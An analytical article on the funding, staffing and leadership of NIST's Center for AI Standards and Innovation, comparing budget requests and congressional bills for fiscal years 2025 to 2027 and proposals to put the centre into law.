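NIST allotted $51.0 million to AI in fiscal year 2025. A 17.5 per cent cut, spread evenly over the laboratories, would have taken $8.9 million of that, almost as much as Congress had allowed for the AI Safety Institute in 2024. The centre had no budget line to protect it, and the request did not mention it. It also depends on the rest of the agency for recruitment, computing and specialists in other fields.

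Against this, NIST had described AI as a priority and put no AI programme on its list of cuts, and the figures the White House later published for AI research were roughly level. But an agency can call something a priority and still cut it. The 2027 request is a useful test, because it again proposed a large cut to the laboratories and this time showed how NIST would divide it:

| Millions of dollars | FY2025 | FY2026 law | FY2027 request |
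|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | 38.0 |
| Cybersecurity and communications networks | 135.2 | 135.2 | 128.1 |
| Core measurement work | 388.8 | 332.0 | 284.7 |
| Other laboratory programmes | 179.1 | 173.3 | 143.3 |
| Laboratory funding | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |

AI is the only programme with an increase, all of which, $16.1 million and 34 posts, would go to CAISI. By 2026 the administration wanted to expand the AI centre while cutting most of NIST, so a deep cut to the laboratories does not have to affect the centre.

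That does not prove that the administration wanted the same in June 2025, when its 2026 request proposed no increase for AI. In the ten months between the two requests, the White House gave CAISI a long list of tasks in its AI strategy, and Congress named the centre in its explanatory statement.

Quantum science is a better guide to what "priority" meant in 2025. NIST had said it would protect both quantum science and AI. It used the same language in 2026 while proposing to cut quantum funding by about a third, back to exactly the 2025 level. Protection therefore seems to have meant no cut below that level. The flat AI figures in the 2026 request fit that reading, so the request probably threatened the centre's growth more than its existence.

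CAISI's absence from the 2026 request also looks less worrying in hindsight. In the 2027 submission, the administration seeks more than twice as much money for the centre, even though the organisation charts still omit it.

Some safety work would have had less secure funding, because NIST does part of it outside the AI programme. For example, its standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA probably belong to biotechnology, which the 2027 request would cut by 35 per cent after inflation. Cybersecurity, also outside the AI programme, would lose 5 per cent.

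### What the $11 million measures

The 2027 submission would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million. NIST calls the $11 million the centre's "existing base", meaning the share of the AI budget line that the centre had before the proposed increase. The $11 million is a planning figure, not a separate appropriation or a record of spending, and equals about a fifth of NIST's AI money.

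The amount is close to the "up to $10 million" in the explanatory statement for 2026. NIST could have given the centre less, but it counted the full amount and a little more as the centre's normal funding, which is fairly good evidence that the Commerce Department was not trying to starve it. (The extra million may be rounding, or work that the centre already did with other base funds.)

In slides from June 16, 2026, Szakal put the proposed figure at $28.0 million. The request had not changed, but Szakal measured the AI line's increase from the $17.0 million in the 2026 law, while the submission's baseline includes another $0.9 million for inflation. Szakal also attributed all $17.0 million to CAISI.

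NIST would spend about $11 million of the proposed increase on rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The rapid tests would continue the work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons that the AI Safety Institute began. The $5 million could pay for a good deal of useful measurement, but also for tests of political bias that have little to do with safety.

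### The staff losses of 2025

NIST was losing staff before the administration sent Congress the detailed request. About 420 employees had left by May 2025, according to Szakal's June 2025 slides. Some took deferred resignation, early retirement or a payment to leave. NIST also reduced its probationary staff, who have weaker job protection because they are new to their posts. The agency was still working out how the losses would affect its programmes.

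The yearly figures show the same drop. The research account paid for the equivalent of 2,650 full-time staff in 2024 and 2,218 in 2025, a fall of 16 per cent. Congress's January 2026 law restored about nine-tenths of the laboratory money the White House wanted to remove, but it did not undo the drop in staff. The administration had proposed cutting 579 of the research account's 2,793 posts. NIST's table for 2026 lists 2,450 posts, a reduction of 343, or nearly three-fifths of the proposed cut.

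The effect on AI work is harder to determine, because Szakal did not divide the 420 by programme. The AI Safety Institute was probably more exposed than most of NIST, since it did most of its hiring in 2024 and new federal employees are usually on probation for at least a year. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, also left, in February 2025. But NIST's figures for its AI programme begin only in 2025, after many of the departures, and its earlier count of 28 AI posts seems to have covered a narrower group.

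| NIST's AI programme | FY2025 | FY2026 (planned) | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding, millions of dollars | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Spending, millions of dollars | 38.2 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Posts | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalent staff | 67 | 82 | 111 |

(Spending here means obligations, the money NIST has paid out or committed through contracts, salaries and grants.)

In 2025 NIST committed $38.2 million to AI, only three-quarters of the money it had allotted. The remaining $12.8 million is more than Congress has ever allowed for the centre in one year. No other laboratory programme had a shortfall close to this. Quantum science and biotechnology each used about 97 per cent of their money.

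If NIST had applied the 17.5 per cent cut evenly, the AI programme would have had about $42 million, still more than it managed to use in 2025. In that year, at least, the main limit on AI work was NIST's ability to use the money, not the amount Congress had provided.

It is less clear why NIST fell so far short. The year's appropriation came in mid-March, and in June NIST was still planning how to invest $10.0 million of it in AI, which left little time to hire people or sign contracts. But quantum science had the same timetable and spent nearly all its money. The difference may have been that the AI centre lost staff and its director early in the year and received a new name and mission in June, though this is a guess. The staffing figures do not settle the question, because full-time equivalents are about 83 per cent of posts in AI and in most other programmes, so NIST may have estimated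 them with a common formula.

NIST planned to rebuild its AI staff faster than the rest of its workforce. Between 2025 and 2026 the AI programme gained 12 posts while the rest of the research account lost 237. AI had 3 per cent of the staff but accounted for 15 of the 63 additional full-time equivalents that NIST expected to pay for in 2026. Although these figures are budget estimates rather than counts of people hired, and cover all of NIST's AI work rather than safety work alone, they suggest a recovery.

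Laboratory funding as a whole fell slightly in 2026, so NIST could expand AI, quantum science and biotechnology only by taking money from other science. The law cut core measurement work by $56.8 million, or 15 per cent, although it was widely described as a rescue of NIST.

CAISI's leadership remained unstable. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Raman was already running an agency of about 2,500 people. An International Business Times headline, *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026), presented Fall's resignation as part of a wider pattern in the administration. A larger appropriation would not have solved CAISI's leadership problem, though uncertain funding may make the director's job harder to fill.

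### What CAISI did, and whether the money arrived

The centre kept working throughout. On September 30, 2025, the last day of the fiscal year, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. During 2026 it made the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST paid for the centre from the research account's base funds, as it had since 2024.

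President Trump signed the 2026 funding law almost four months into the fiscal year, and NIST's spending plan was still under executive review at the end of March. Szakal's June timeline again lists the plan as under review and has no entry for its approval, so it may still have been under review in mid-June, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left. The entry could also be left over from the March slides.

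This kind of delay does not stop an agency from paying its existing staff, but it makes new projects and contracts difficult. It also made NIST's forecast look optimistic. The agency expected to spend $70.0 million on AI in 2026, including about $14 million in leftover funds, which would be 83 per cent more than in 2025. NIST does not necessarily lose money it doesn't spend. Its research account carried $81.0 million from 2025 into 2026, so a late plan mostly means lost time.

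Delays may harm NIST's AI work more than most of its other work. A reference material is still useful if it arrives six months late, but a model test delayed that long may describe a system that its developer has already replaced.

The submission's spending tables list AI as a single programme, so they do not show how much of the $70.0 million was for CAISI or how much the centre spent. The $11 million base is the nearest available figure.

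### Was $10 million enough?

The centre was supposed to use that money to test American and foreign models, write guidelines, help other agencies and represent American interests abroad. NIST expects to publish four rapid-testing reports on advanced models in 2027 with the existing funding, and eight with the increase. Without more money, it expects to publish only five in 2031.

Four published reports a year is not many when several American and Chinese companies each release more than one major model a year. But published reports are an incomplete measure of the centre's testing, because much of it is for developers and the rest of the government and may never become public.

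Salaries are another constraint. NIST planned to pay the most senior scientists and engineers among its 34 new staff about $169,000 a year, far less than they could earn at the companies whose models they would test. The new staff would include ten AI research and evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity. NIST assumed that the posts would be empty for a quarter of the first year, which seems reasonable, or even optimistic, given the experience of 2025.

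Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest equivalent abroad. It said in 2025 that it had £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's base budget. The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because the British institute also gives grants to outside researchers and NIST has about $45 million of AI work outside CAISI. But NIST's budget for all its AI work, $56.0 million, is still smaller than the British institute's, and most of it does not go to testing the most advanced models.

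It is not clear that CAISI should have had a budget as large as its British counterpart's at once. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and it can call on experts in other agencies, so $10 million buys more than it would for an outside laboratory. NIST also could not use all its AI money in 2025, and a sudden eightfold increase for a centre with vacant posts and no permanent director would probably have left another large unspent balance.

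Even so, $10 million looks too small for the centre's work after the first year or so of rebuilding. The administration reached much the same conclusion when it asked for $27 million and cited "rapidly expanding demands" on the centre.

### The figures for fiscal year 2027

The House Appropriations Committee has proposed less money for CAISI than the White House did this time. Its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) recommends up to $15 million for the centre, which would also have to cover a new grant programme for making AI chips more secure and verifying where they are. The increase for testing models could therefore be much less than $5 million.

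The committee would also require NIST to produce, within 180 days of the law's enactment, a voluntary framework for securing AI systems throughout their use and guidance on the risks of open-source models, including malicious modification. The committee set aside no separate amount for either task, but it recommended up to $6 million for standards on screening synthetic DNA.

Advocates had asked for more. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation published the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urged the committee's leaders to give NIST's AI work "full resourcing".

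The House committee again came close to the President's figure for the laboratories, this time going below it. Its bill, *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), reported on May 15, would provide $725.4 million, which is $3.8 million less than the request and 14 per cent less than in 2026. House Appropriations Committee Democrats pointed to the $119 million cut from 2026, which is easy to miss because the research account as a whole, including earmarks, would get $1 billion.

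The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, puts NIST's total at $1.1 billion, compared with $1.3 billion in the House bill. The summary does not separate earmarks from NIST's own money or give CAISI's share. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for NIST's research in fields including AI.

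In early December 2026, NIST was operating under a continuing resolution due to expire on December 11. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described both the funding levels and the rules on how agencies must spend the money as unsettled. Until Congress passes a full-year law, CAISI is not assured of the $16 million increase, and another year-long resolution would probably leave its funding near the 2026 level.

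### Bills to put the centre into law

A statute would protect CAISI from a Commerce Secretary who wanted to close it. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for such a bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call reported that the bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032.

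An authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate money, so appropriators could still give the centre $10 million or nothing. The authorised amount matters mainly as a signal to them. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher amount but did not want the dispute to endanger the bill.

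Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. After 2025, that limit may matter as much as its funding.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would also establish the centre in law. The draft has support from both parties, since Lori Trahan is a Massachusetts Democrat. But it will be harder to pass because it would override many state AI laws, which is much more contentious than having the government test AI models.
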